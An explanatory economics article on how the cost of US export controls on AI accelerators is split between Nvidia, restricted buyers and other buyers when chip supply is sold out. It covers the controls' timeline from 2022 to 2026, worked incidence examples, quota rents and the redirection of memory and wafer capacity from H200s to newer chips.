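# Who bears the cost of compute controls when AI chips are sold out

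## What do the controls restrict, and what does "sold out" mean?

Compute controls are government limits on who may buy or use the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence. The best-known are those of the United States, which has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022 and has widened, tightened and partly loosened that requirement several times. Over the same years, demand for the chips has outgrown the factories that make them. So when a government forbids a sale and another customer is already waiting, it is unclear who loses money. The loss could fall on the company that designs the chip, the buyer it has to turn away, other buyers, or firms further up the supply chain. Economists call this the question of incidence: who ends up paying for a tax or restriction, whoever it formally falls on. For example, tenants bear part of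 a tax on landlords if it raises their rents.

### Who designs, makes and buys the chips

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was originally made for drawing images on a screen. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core of AI work is multiplying tables of numbers, which suits GPUs because they do many multiplications at once. It also finds that the American firm Nvidia dominates the market, and that its rivals AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap in performance without winning over many customers. Nvidia's chip generations are, in order, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Rubin, which it sells in systems called Vera Rubin. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have their own accelerators, called the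 TPU, Trainium and Maia respectively.

Nvidia, AMD and Google outsource the manufacturing of their accelerators. Nearly all the leading American accelerators come from TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer with almost 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Each accelerator needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. TSMC makes the processor on a silicon wafer. HBM consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States together have close to 80% of the HBM market, and Samsung has most of the rest. Finally, TSMC joins the processor and memory in the packaging step, using a process it calls CoWoS.

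The buyers are mostly large companies. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle buy AI chips and rent out time on them to customers that include AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and xAI buy chips for their own data centres. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of a company filing, reports that the very largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to late October 2026. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Below, "open buyers" are customers like these, who can buy without a limit, and "restricted buyers" are those whom the controls bar or limit, most of them Chinese firms.

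### The controls, by date

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the export rules. Its stated reason for them is national security, and in 2022 it said that China used advanced chips to build weapons and improve military decision-making. Legally, the controls are licence requirements. An exporter applies, and the result depends heavily on the bureau's review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the bureau refuses by default, while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each application.

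- October 2022: in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau announced the first broad controls on advanced chips, and on chipmaking equipment, for China.
- October 2023: the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 rules, with new performance thresholds and wider geographic reach.
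- April 2025: the government told Nvidia that the H20, a weaker chip it sold in China, now needed a licence, as Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* recounts.
- December 2025: President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.
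- January 2026: the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that include protecting supply to US customers.
- November 2026: the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

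Several of these steps responded to moves by vendors, the companies that design and sell the accelerators. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia brought out the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower links between chips, so that they fell below the threshold. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) describes how the October 2023 rule closed that route. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, and the April 2025 requirement covered that chip too. The H200, by contrast, is a full-strength chip from 2024, one generation behind the Blackwells. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing its export cuts the performance gap that the controls create from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

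The rules also increasingly depend on which firm uses a chip rather than where the chip is shipped. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* that from 17 November 2023 a controlled chip needed a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer had its headquarters in a restricted country. Quartz (2026) reported that new guidance in May 2026 restated that the requirement covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, suggesting that this had remained unclear to some. A Chinese firm could still rent American chips in a third country's data centre and use them over the internet, and the bureau's November 2026 rule tries to stop this on a large scale. The rule leaves out commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, and its licence requirement for the five named countries does not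 apply to companies with headquarters in the United States, provided that the exporter files reports.

The rule took effect on 19 November. A week later, Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reported that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. So the restricted buyers now include some firms that have nothing to do with China, at least until they obtain licences.

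### Prices and queues

Suppose a concert hall has 1,000 seats and charges $50 a ticket, and 3,000 people want to go at that price. The hall is sold out, and $50 is the posted price, the one the seller actually charges. If only 1,000 people would still want a ticket at $120, then $120 is the clearing price, at which the quantity people want equals the quantity on offer. If only 600 people wanted to come at $50, the hall would have slack, meaning empty seats.

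Accelerators are sold out when buyers want more of them at the vendor's price than the factories can make, and there is slack when capacity exceeds what buyers want at that price. Both definitions mention the price because any good would sell out if it were cheap enough, and a vendor can usually shorten a queue by charging more. Prices in the chip industry appear to have lagged behind demand. IFP cites reports that some customers offered TSMC double its regular price to secure supply, as one would expect if the regular price were well below the market-clearing price.

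Posted prices for the accelerators themselves are only a rough guide to what big customers pay, since those customers negotiate in private. IFP reports that Chinese buyers ordered H200s at around $27,000 each, while online sellers in the United States were asking roughly $30,000 to $34,000. A large cloud company might have paid less than either.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so it had about $75 left from every $100 in sales after paying to have the goods made. If Nvidia loses a $100 order before work on the chip has started, and nothing replaces the order, it loses roughly $75. If the chip has already been made and nobody else wants it, the loss is closer to the full $100. If the next customer in the queue buys the chip at the same price, Nvidia loses nothing.

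### Chips, capacity and cloud time

People in the industry say "sold out" about finished chips, the capacity to make them and rented cloud time. One of these can be sold out while another is still available, and the H200 is the clearest example.

Finished H200s were not scarce at the end of 2025, when Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock. According to IFP, combined recorded sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. By then, customers had moved on to Blackwells and had 3.6 million on order.

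Capacity to make new accelerators was scarce. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometre production, which Rubin and Google's newest TPU use, was three times what it could supply. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had sold their output through 2026, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. Packaging capacity was full until at least the middle of 2026, and Nvidia held more than half of that year's projected output from CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process. An accelerator needs all three inputs, so the scarcest one limits how many can be made.

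Most of this evidence dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and shortages can ease. Newer evidence suggests that supply is still tight, but it is less direct. Nvidia's supply commitments, the purchases it has promised its suppliers, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports strong first sales of the newest systems. The commitments show how much Nvidia expects to sell, but they don't prove that factories have no spare capacity. IFP expected no mass production from the new SK Hynix and Micron memory plants before 2027.

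Cloud time was also short, even for old chips. Nvidia executives said in February 2026 that Hopper chips, and much of the six-year-old Ampere generation, had sold out in the cloud. The typical rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, though one would normally expect an ageing chip to get cheaper.

A chip could sit in a warehouse while its rental time was sold out. One likely reason is that cloud companies with limited space and electricity prefer to fill them with newer chips. Price is another likely reason, as IFP suggests that US customers might take more H200s if Nvidia charged less. Who bears the cost of a blocked sale depends on whether the chip has already been made. If the government blocks the sale of an H200 that is already in the warehouse, the vendor has to find somebody else who wants an H200. If TSMC has not started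 making the chip, the vendor needs only a customer for something else that the same machines and memory can produce.

### What the two sides say

Vendors say the controls cost them billions, and their accounts support this. *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025) reports the charge Nvidia took when the H20 lost its market, and notes that the same restriction covered AMD's MI308. Marc Einstein of Counterpoint Research thought that Nvidia could absorb the immediate loss, but that the controls would speed up China's efforts to make better chips of its own.

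Supporters of the controls answer that the vendor sells each refused chip, or the capacity to make it, to an unrestricted buyer instead. This is usually called redirection. IFP points to early March 2026, when Nvidia was waiting for Beijing to approve imports of the H200 and reportedly switched production capacity to Vera Rubin chips for American customers. The delay there was on the Chinese side, but a refusal in Washington would presumably free the same capacity. Nvidia made a similar point when the October 2023 rule came out, telling investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect "given the strength of demand for our products worldwide", as Hetzner reports.

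These positions are more compatible than they sound. The H20 was made for one market and probably had few buyers elsewhere, so Nvidia could lose billions on its stock of them in the same year that it sold every Blackwell it could get. The harder disagreement is over the sales that never happened. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter after October 2026, assuming none from data-centre accelerators in China. That fits the view of the controls' supporters that chips were redirected to other customers, but a company can grow very fast and still be losing sales. The refused Chinese orders were a real loss to Nvidia only if TSMC and the memory makers could have produced them on top of everybody else's. Otherwise, Nvidia would have had to take those chips away from another customer.

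## What does trade economics predict when supply is fixed?

Economists generally expect the cost of a tax or restriction on a trade to fall most heavily on the side that can adjust least. Take a tax of $100 a month on every rented flat in a town. If landlords can easily turn flats into offices, some will, rents will rise, and tenants will pay much of the tax. But if the town has a fixed number of flats with no other use, the rent that fills them all is the same as before the tax, so the landlords pay the whole $100. It doesn't matter whether the landlord or the tenant hands the money to the government, because the rent adjusts to compensate.

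Elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1%. *Regulated Prices, Rent-Seeking, and Consumer Surplus* (Bulow and Klemperer, 2012) explains that in a competitive market, the share of a cost increase that reaches buyers equals the elasticity of supply divided by the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand. If the two are equal, buyers pay half of the increase. If supply cannot respond, its elasticity is zero and buyers pay none of the increase. In most markets, buyers pay part of it. Bulow and Klemperer cite estimates for 23 countries in which 46% of a change in exchange rates reached prices in the short run and 64% in the long run.

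The supply of accelerators is nearly fixed for now. IFP reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2026 that the company would sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 and still not meet demand. Unlike the tax on flats, though, a ban need not leave the vendor with the whole cost, because it shuts out only one group of buyers and the vendor can sell the same number of chips to the others.

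### When the vendor charges the clearing price

Suppose a vendor can make at most 100,000 chips a year. (The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) If P is the price in thousands of dollars, open buyers want 380 − 10P thousand chips and restricted buyers want 50 − P thousand. Each $1,000 increase in price reduces open demand by 10,000 chips and restricted demand by 1,000. The restricted buyers are a small group, but some would pay almost $50,000 for a chip, while no open buyer would pay more than $38,000.

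The market clears at $30,000 per chip, where open and restricted buyers together demand 100,000 chips. Open buyers take 80,000, restricted buyers take 20,000, and the vendor earns $3 billion.

Now the government bans sales to the restricted buyers. Open buyers still want only 80,000 chips at $30,000, so the vendor has 20,000 left over. It lowers the price to $28,000, at which open buyers buy all 100,000.

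- The vendor loses $2,000 on each of 100,000 chips, or $200 million. It makes as many chips as before, so its costs don't change and the whole sum comes out of its profit.
- Restricted buyers also lose $200 million. The 20,000 chips they would have bought were worth between $30,000 and $50,000 to them, so on average they would have gained $10,000 on each.
- Open buyers gain $180 million. They save $2,000 on each of the 80,000 chips they would have bought anyway, and gain an average of $1,000 on each of the other 20,000.

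These add up to a net loss of $220 million. This excludes the security benefit the ban is meant to provide and any effect on rival vendors, who would probably have to match the lower price.

The vendor turned away orders worth $600 million but lost $200 million. Most of that loss goes to its other customers through lower prices. If the vendor's owners and those customers are all American, Americans as a group lose $20 million.

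*Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) extends the principles of tax incidence to imperfect competition, which is relevant because Nvidia has so much of the market. In the example, even a monopolist would sell all 100,000 chips after the ban, rather than make fewer to avoid cutting its price, if each chip costs about $7,500 to make. That is a quarter of the original price, roughly in line with Nvidia's gross margin. Selling the last chip adds about $18,000 to revenue, even after the slight price cut for all buyers needed to sell it. If open buyers responded much less to price, a monopolist might leave some capacity idle.

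### How far the price falls

There is a shortcut for estimating the fall in price. Elasticity is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price, so the change in price is the change in quantity divided by the elasticity. The change in quantity is the number of redirected chips as a share of what open buyers already bought:

fall in the open price ≈ redirected chips as a share of open sales ÷ elasticity of open demand

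In the example, open buyers have to take 20,000 chips on top of their 80,000, an increase of 25%. At $30,000, raising the price by $1,000 (3.33%) would cut their orders by 10,000 (12.5%), so the elasticity is 3.75. Dividing 25% by 3.75 gives a price fall of 6.7%, from $30,000 to $28,000. The formula is exact here because the demand curve is a straight line. If the elasticity stayed at 3.75 as the price fell, the fall would be 5.8%, so the formula works best when the redirected share is small.

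The elasticity of 3.75 is made up, like the other numbers, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the table, open sales before the ban stay at 80,000 chips, and only how strongly open buyers respond to price varies.

| Elasticity of open demand | Price after the ban | Fall in price | Vendor's loss | Open buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $27,000 | 10% | $300m | $270m |
| 3.75 | $28,000 | 6.7% | $200m | $180m |
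| 7.5 | $29,000 | 3.3% | $100m | $90m |

The formula doesn't include how much the restricted buyers value the chips. If they would have paid $200,000 for a chip rather than $50,000, they would lose far more from the ban, but the vendor would lose the same amount, as long as the buyers would still have bought 20,000 chips at $30,000.

### When the vendor posts a lower price

Now suppose the same vendor fixes its price at $25,000. Open buyers want 130,000 chips at that price and restricted buyers want 25,000, for a total of 155,000. The vendor has only 100,000 to sell, so it must ration them. Suppose it again sells 80,000 to open buyers and 20,000 to restricted buyers, earning $2.5 billion.

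After a ban, the vendor sells the 20,000 chips to open buyers who were still waiting, at $25,000 each. Its revenue is still $2.5 billion. The open buyers' unmet demand falls from 50,000 chips to 30,000, and only the restricted buyers lose.

The restricted buyers lose more than they did at the clearing price, because they had been paying less than that price. If the chips went to the buyers who valued them most, the restricted buyers' chips were worth $40,000 each to them on average and cost $25,000, so they lose $300 million. The open buyers who get those chips instead value them at about $29,000 each, and gain $80 million.

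| Effect of the ban | Vendor charges the clearing price | Vendor posts $25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | falls from $30,000 to $28,000 | stays at $25,000 |
| Vendor | −$200m | 0 |
| Open buyers | +$180m | +$80m |
| Restricted buyers | −$200m | −$300m |
| Net | −$220m | −$220m |

At any price, the ban moves the same 20,000 chips from buyers who value them at $40,000 on average to buyers who value them at $29,000, so the net loss is the same. The price affects only how the vendor and the buyers share that loss.

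That equality depends on the chips going to whoever values them most, which isn't guaranteed when there is a queue. Bulow and Klemperer point out that widely used textbooks assume it without discussion. They analyze the case where the seller instead allocates goods by lottery among everyone willing to pay the posted price. With a lottery inside each group of buyers, the restricted buyers lose $250 million, open buyers gain $130 million and the net loss is only $120 million. The ban does less damage because the lottery had already given some chips to buyers who valued them less. Bulow and Klemperer also show that customers as a group can be worse off with a low price and a lottery than with the clearing price, even if supply doesn't shrink. This happens when a few buyers value the good far more than the rest and miss out. Customers may also spend money on getting ahead in the queue, which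 reduces their benefit from the low price.

The vendor loses nothing from the ban at $25,000, or at any other posted price up to $28,000, because open buyers will take all 100,000 chips at those prices. If it posted $29,000, it would have to cut the price to $28,000 to sell them all, and would lose $100 million. The vendor avoids a loss if the discount it already gives is at least as large as the fall in price that the ban would cause.

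### Why charge less than buyers would pay?

Posting a price of $25,000 rather than $30,000 costs the vendor in the example $500 million a year, far more than the ban costs at the clearing price. Nvidia says it does something similar. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang why Nvidia didn't sell scarce chips to the highest bidder. Huang said that it never did, and called the idea "a bad business practice". He said Nvidia keeps to its quoted price even if demand soars, and fills orders first in, first out, though a customer whose data centre isn't ready may have to wait. Huang has an interest in customers believing this, but Nvidia also has good commercial reasons to do it.

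*An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (Gilbert and Klemperer, 1993) studies sellers whose customers must invest before they can use the product. It finds that such a seller can earn more by setting a single price and rationing in shortages than by always charging a market-clearing price, because the bargain customers get in a shortage repays them for investing. This seems to fit accelerators well. A cloud company has to plan data centres long before the chips arrive, and it would be warier of building around Nvidia's chips if it expected Nvidia to take all the benefit whenever they were scarce.

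Long relationships can have a similar effect. In *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure*, Carlton (1991) argued that it can make sense for sellers who know their customers to ration in busy periods, by refusing new customers and setting quotas for established ones. He cited evidence that several industries do this.

Scrutiny from customers and regulators may also discourage Nvidia from raising prices. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, found in telephone surveys that people think it unfair for a firm to raise prices just because demand has risen, but acceptable if its profits are under threat. Kahneman and colleagues also discuss the idea that customers punish unfair firms in the long run. Nvidia's biggest customers could do that, since several are designing their own chips. A firm with most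 of a market also has to think about regulators.

Nvidia's memory suppliers have raised prices sharply. C.C. Wei of TSMC, another Nvidia supplier, told shareholders in June 2026 that his company wouldn't copy their sudden "400% hikes", though he envied their margins, according to KrASIA's *TSMC "not afraid of competition" as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*. So the memory makers seem closer to charging the market-clearing price, and TSMC closer to a posted price with a queue. If a ban reduced total demand for memory, memory prices would probably fall, while TSMC would probably just have a shorter queue.

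Nvidia's prices are not completely fixed, though. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reported that the companies that build Nvidia servers had told large customers to expect increases from early 2027, as memory costs rose sharply. Customers may accept this more easily than an increase that doesn't reflect higher costs. With fixed supply, a vendor already charging the clearing price can't pass on a higher cost, because some chips would then go unsold. If customers pay 15% more and still buy every chip, the old price was probably below the clearing price, although demand may also have grown in the meantime and raised the clearing price.

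Aizcorbe (2007), in *Japanese exchange rates, export restraints, and auto prices in the 1980s*, applied similar reasoning to cars. In 1981, Japan agreed to limit the number of cars it exported to the United States. While such a limit binds, a stronger yen makes Japanese cars more expensive to supply but shouldn't change how many are sold, so it should have little effect on prices. Aizcorbe found that after 1986 a stronger yen raised the prices of American-made cars, and concluded that the limit was no longer restricting exports. The evidence for the earlier years was inconclusive. A limit on chip exports would likewise cost nobody anything if buyers wanted fewer chips than it allowed.

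### Sellers who profit from a limit

Some sellers profit from trade restrictions. When a government caps imports of a good, the domestic price rises, and whoever holds the right to sell the imports collects the difference, which economists call a quota rent. According to Godek (1991), in *Foreign Profits and the Political Economy of Quotas*, governments usually give these rights to foreign producers based on their past market share, so the producers receive the money that a tariff would have raised for the government. In Godek's worked example, foreign producers profit most when a quota lets in about 69% of what they would sell under free trade. They do at least as well as under free trade unless the quota cuts their sales by more than 61.5%.

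The limit on Japanese cars seems to have worked this way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate that 80% of what American consumers lost through higher prices for Japanese cars went to the Japanese carmakers. *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes, 1999) evaluated the policy's effects on consumers and firms' profits, and the tariff revenue the US government gave up. In *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, the economist Feenstra expected the carmakers to send more expensive models, because the agreement limited the number of cars and not their value.

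A cap on chip exports could help the vendor in the same way. Suppose that the government in the invented example lets restricted buyers have 10,000 chips instead of none. They would pay $40,000 per chip, and open buyers would pay $29,000 per chip for the other 90,000. The vendor would earn $3.01 billion, slightly more than with no control. It would earn more than with no control under any cap between about 9,100 and 20,000 chips. With the 10,000-chip cap, restricted buyers would lose $150 million, and the net loss would be $55 million, a quarter of the net loss from a full ban.

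Godek found that the benefit to exporters disappears as their supply becomes fixed. The chip case differs because Godek's exporters sell in only one market, so whatever the quota keeps out goes unsold. The chip vendor sells the withheld chips to open buyers for almost as much as before.

This depends on the vendor charging restricted buyers more and keeping the extra money, which a government could take through a fee. There is little sign that Nvidia has been charging such a premium. Chinese buyers reportedly agreed to pay less for an H200 than online sellers in the United States were asking. Under a complete ban, the vendor collects no premium from restricted buyers because it sells them nothing.

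### Goods that go to another country

Trade economists have also measured redirection, which they call trade deflection. Bown and Crowley (2007), in *Trade deflection and trade depression*, modelled three countries, each with one firm that sells in all of them. When country A puts a duty on country B's goods, B's firm sells less in A and more in country C. This result requires that each extra unit costs more to make than the one before. Selling less in A then makes the next unit cheaper to produce, so the firm sells more in C. If every unit cost the same, losing sales in A would give the firm no reason to sell more in C. A sold-out factory is an extreme case of rising costs, because it can't make another unit at any cost until it loses a customer.

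Bown and Crowley tested the model on Japanese exports of about 4,800 products to 37 countries between 1992 and 2001. When the United States put an anti-dumping duty (a tariff on goods it judged unfairly cheap) on a Japanese product, Japan's exports of that product to the average other country rose by 5–7%. In a related study of the European Union, Bown and Crowley (2006) estimated that a quarter to a third of the trade that American duties seemed to have destroyed had gone to the EU instead. Japanese firms also charged substantially less there, similar to the fall in price from $30,000 to $28,000.

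Those were ordinary industries, where many firms presumably had spare capacity or could cut production. The total share redirected to all other countries must also have been higher than the EU's share alone. Still, a quarter to a third is well short of the full redirection in the invented example, so it matters a great deal whether chip supply is fixed.

There are two reasons to expect more redirection with chips than with the goods that Bown and Crowley studied. First, the countries that receive redirected chips have little reason to keep them out. Governments usually impose import duties to protect their own producers, and producers elsewhere then complain when the goods are redirected to their markets. After the United States restricted steel imports in March 2002, the EU feared that it would receive up to 15 million extra tonnes a year, more than half of what it already imported, and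 it put up barriers of its own. Chip controls are imposed by the exporting country, and the countries that receive the redirected chips have been short of them. Second, the vendor may not need to cut its price. Bown and Crowley's firms sell more in a country only by accepting a lower price there, whereas a vendor with a queue can send the chips to the next customer.

Their model is too optimistic in one respect, though. Each firm in the model makes a single product that it can sell anywhere, which was not true of Nvidia's H20.

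## Can a chip refused to one buyer become a chip for another?

A vendor that has to refuse an order can sell the finished chip to another buyer or, if production hasn't started, have the factory make a different chip. The vendor in the invented example didn't face this choice, because it made one kind of chip that every buyer wanted. Nvidia makes several kinds, and most open buyers want something newer than the H200, so redirection mostly means using the wafers, memory and packaging meant for an H200 to make a Blackwell or Rubin chip. How well that works depends on which inputs the chips share and who controls them.

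### The scarcest input sets the output

Extra wafers can't make up for a shortage of memory or packaging, nor can extra memory or packaging make up for a shortage of wafers. Suppose that in one month Nvidia can get enough wafers for 80,000 of its Blackwell B200 chips, enough packaging for 70,000 and enough memory for 60,000. It can finish 60,000. If a government then blocked an order for another chip, and this freed only enough wafers for 5,000 more B200s, Nvidia would still finish 60,000 because it would have no memory for the extra processors. If the blocked order freed memory for 5,000 more, Nvidia would finish 65,000. Memory for 15,000 more would raise the total only to 70,000, because packaging would then run out.

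A blocked H200 order frees some of each of the three inputs, so Nvidia should be able to make at least a few other chips. The number depends on how much of the scarcest input each chip uses.

Vendors can't easily buy the scarce input elsewhere. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of each stage of the supply chain by summing the squares of firms' market shares. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, because one firm does close to 90% of it. Akimitsu also argues that such an input is a small part of the final product's cost, so its price barely changes that cost, and the main danger is losing the input altogether. If so, a chip designer short of memory should be willing to pay well above the usual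 price for a few more stacks, and memory freed from one order is unlikely to sit unused for long.

### Identical inputs and shared machines

IFP distinguishes two ways chips can compete. Under "unit rivalry", two chips use exactly the same part, so each part that goes into one is unavailable for the other. Under "capacity rivalry", they use different parts made on largely the same equipment, with 70% overlap as a rough threshold. The table shows IFP's assessment of how the H200 competes with newer chips at each stage.

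| Input | What the H200 uses | Newer chips that use the same part or process | Newer chips that share equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC's 4N process | None | Blackwell, Rubin, Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium3 |
| Memory | HBM3e in stacks of eight layers | B200, TPU v7, AMD's MI325X | Rubin, Trainium3 |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | TPU v7, AMD's MI355X | Blackwell, Rubin |

Much of the same equipment can make older and newer chips. TSMC says its recent generations of wafer production share 85–90% of their tools, and it regularly converts older lines to newer processes. In memory, SK Hynix and Micron use the same production process to make the layers for HBM3e and its successor, HBM4, which Rubin uses. Samsung uses a different one for HBM4.

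The two kinds of rivalry work at different speeds. Nvidia buys HBM3e stacks for both the H200 and the B200, so it can move a stack from one to the other without any change by its suppliers. Moving from H200s to Rubins takes longer because TSMC and the memory makers have to change what they produce, and they plan production well in advance. IFP therefore expects this slower substitution mainly when H200 production continues for some time. By the same reasoning, refusing sales through a ban that everyone expects to last should free more capacity for Rubins than a delayed licence would.

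IFP was asking a slightly different question, namely whether exports to China take chips away from American customers. It says that making new chips for China diverts capacity if three conditions hold:

- Chinese and American orders compete for at least one of the same inputs.
- At least one of those shared inputs is in short supply.
- The inputs used for the Chinese orders would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

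It considered all three highly likely for H200s made in 2026. The January 2026 export rule has its own legal test for diversion. Redirection is the same trade-off in reverse. If making an H200 for China takes part of a Blackwell from an American customer, refusing the H200 gives that part back.

The third condition has to change when the question is whether the vendor loses money. Nvidia can sell the replacement chip to any permitted buyer, American or not, but the chip has to be one of Nvidia's. If Google gets the capacity for its TPUs instead, American customers may be no worse off, but Nvidia has still lost a sale.

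### Four H200s for three B200s

An H200 has six stacks of memory and a B200 has eight, so the 600,000 stacks in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 can do about 4,500 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI, while an H200 can do about 1,979 trillion. The 75,000 B200s would have about 1.7 times the processing power of the 100,000 H200s.

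On these figures, each H200 sent to China deprives American customers of more computing power than China gains. IFP gets even higher ratios for some other chips, with nearly 2 for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3 and close to 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. These comparisons are looser because AMD and Amazon use a different number format and none of the three chips uses the same memory stacks as the H200.

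Nvidia reportedly made about 250,000 H200s for China in the first months of 2026. By the same arithmetic, the memory in those chips could have gone into at most 187,500 B200s, or about 5% of the 3.6 million Blackwells that customers had on order at the end of 2025. Unrestricted buyers might have got their chips somewhat sooner, but they would still have faced a long wait.

These numbers are upper limits because they assume that memory makers produce the same number of stacks whatever Nvidia orders. If the makers produced a fifth of the stacks in an H200 order only because of that order, 100,000 H200s would displace 60,000 B200s rather than 75,000, and the ratio of processing power lost by American customers to that gained by China would fall from 1.7 to about 1.4. If about 41% of the stacks were additional, the ratio would be 1, and American customers would lose as much processing power as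 China gained.

When memory supply responds to demand, a ban also costs the vendor sales. If the government blocks an order for 100,000 H200s and memory makers produce 120,000 fewer stacks as a result, Nvidia can redirect only the other 480,000 and loses sales equivalent to 20,000 H200s. The more flexible supply is, the less exports harm open buyers and the more a ban costs the vendor.

Memory supply was probably a little flexible even in early 2026, although new plants would not open for some time. Memory makers can use much of the same capacity for ordinary memory and HBM. IFP notes that Nvidia was expected to cut output of some gaming graphics cards by as much as 30–40% to free memory for AI chips. To that extent, an H200 for China may have displaced gaming cards rather than B200s.

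The 1.7 figure also assumes that memory was the scarcest input. If wafers were scarcer at the time, the figure would be closer to 1.1. The B200 joins two processor dies (pieces of silicon), each about as large as the H200's single die, so the wafers for 100,000 H200s would make only about 50,000 B200s, with about 1.1 times the total processing power.

### Which chip earns more from the same memory

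A business with more orders than it can fill should rank its products by the margin they earn per unit of whatever is scarce, and work down the list until the scarce input runs out. Suppose a baker has one oven. A cake earns $10 and takes an hour of oven time, while a tray of rolls earns $6 and takes half an hour. The baker should make rolls because they earn $12 per hour of oven time, even though a cake earns more than a tray of rolls.

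If memory is scarce, Nvidia has to compare the margin it earns per memory stack on each chip, starting with revenue. Chinese buyers reportedly ordered H200s at around $27,000 each, or $4,500 for each of the six stacks. A B200 has eight stacks, so it would have to sell for $36,000 to bring in as much per stack. Large buyers negotiate B200 prices in private, so this break-even price is more useful than any quoted price. If B200s sell for less, Nvidia would lose revenue by refusing the H200 order, even if it redirected every stack. If they sell for more, Nvidia would bring in more revenue by making B200s, and would have a reason to turn down Chinese orders even without a ban.

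There is some reason to think the B200 clears that bar. It does about 2.3 times as many calculations a second as the H200. If buyers paid the same price per unit of processing power for both chips, a B200 would be worth about $61,000, and Nvidia could discount that by 40% and still match the H200. This is only a rough guide, because buyers also care about factors such as memory and the cost of moving to a new system.

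Margins complicate the comparison slightly. secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% next quarter. If, for illustration, the H200 earned a margin of 75% and the B200 71%, the break-even price of a B200 would rise from $36,000 to about $38,000. If Nvidia paid a government fee on H200 sales, the break-even price would be lower.

If wafers are scarce, the break-even price is much higher. A B200 uses about twice as much processor silicon as an H200, so it would have to sell for around $54,000 to bring in as much revenue per wafer. At $45,000, for example, it would bring in more revenue than an H200 per unit of memory but less per wafer. When both memory and wafers are scarce, the vendor can't simply rank the chips and has to find the mix that earns the most within all its limits. It could therefore sensibly keep making some H200s during a shortage,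 even with a long queue for Blackwells.

### The switch in March 2026

The best evidence that Nvidia can redirect capacity is a Financial Times report of 5 March 2026 that it had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin. The newspaper cited two people with knowledge of the matter, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China bound H200 output shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Nvidia and TSMC did not immediately comment. The week before, Nvidia had said that its American licences covered "small amounts" of H200s.

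Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) reports that the US had approved H200 sales in January, but Beijing was restricting purchases to support Chinese chipmakers. Asia Times, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia had decided it could not stay in regulatory limbo between the two countries.

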